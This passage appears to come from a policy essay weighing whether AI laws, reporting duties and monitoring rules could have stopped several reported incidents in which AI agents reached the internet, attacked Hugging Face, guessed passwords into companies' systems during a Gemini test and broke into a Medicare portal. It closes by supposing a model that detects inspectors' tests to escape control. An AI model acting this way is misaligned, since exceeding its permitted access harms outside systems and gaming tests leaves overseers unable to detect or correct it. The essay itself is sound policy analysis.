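Existing rules did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. California's law had been in force for six months. The EU's duties had applied for nearly a year, but the Commission could not enforce them until three weeks after the attack. Earlier enforcement might have made OpenAI more careful, but neither law specifically required it to monitor its agents' reasoning during tests.

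Requiring an off switch would not have helped either, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but saw no need to do so before the attack. The Machinery Regulation does not apply to agents without bodies.

A wider duty to report might have done more. If OpenAI had noticed the RubyGems activity and been required to report it in May, officials would have had at least six weeks before the main attack to ask how the agents had reached the internet. They might have missed the danger, as OpenAI's own staff did, but unlike the staff, they would not have been trying to finish a test. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the problem. If regulators had issued such an order in early June and enforced it properly, it would have had a good chance of preventing the attack.

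Some simple rules might also have worked. A rule against running such tests without monitoring could have been enough, if OpenAI is right that its current system would have raised the alarm in time. Anthropic's incidents began with tests that were connected to the internet by mistake, and an inspector could check for that without knowing how a model works. But such rules are easy to write in hindsight, and although they would catch a company that repeated these mistakes, they might not catch one that made a new mistake.

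Other cases are harder. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that it had guessed passwords it treated as within the test's scope. The model needed clearer limits on which systems it could touch, which a general duty to reduce systemic risk doesn't supply. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research and presumably needed the internet, so prevention would have required monitoring everyday work as well as tests. Prompt notice was a more realistic aim. Under a 72-hour rule that covered such breaches, Australia would have learned of this one by mid-August instead of 10 September.

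All these rules depend on someone noticing a problem. A model with the goal of escaping control could pass inspectors' tests if it could detect them. Its developer would then have nothing to report, and the authorities would have no reason to order it switched off.
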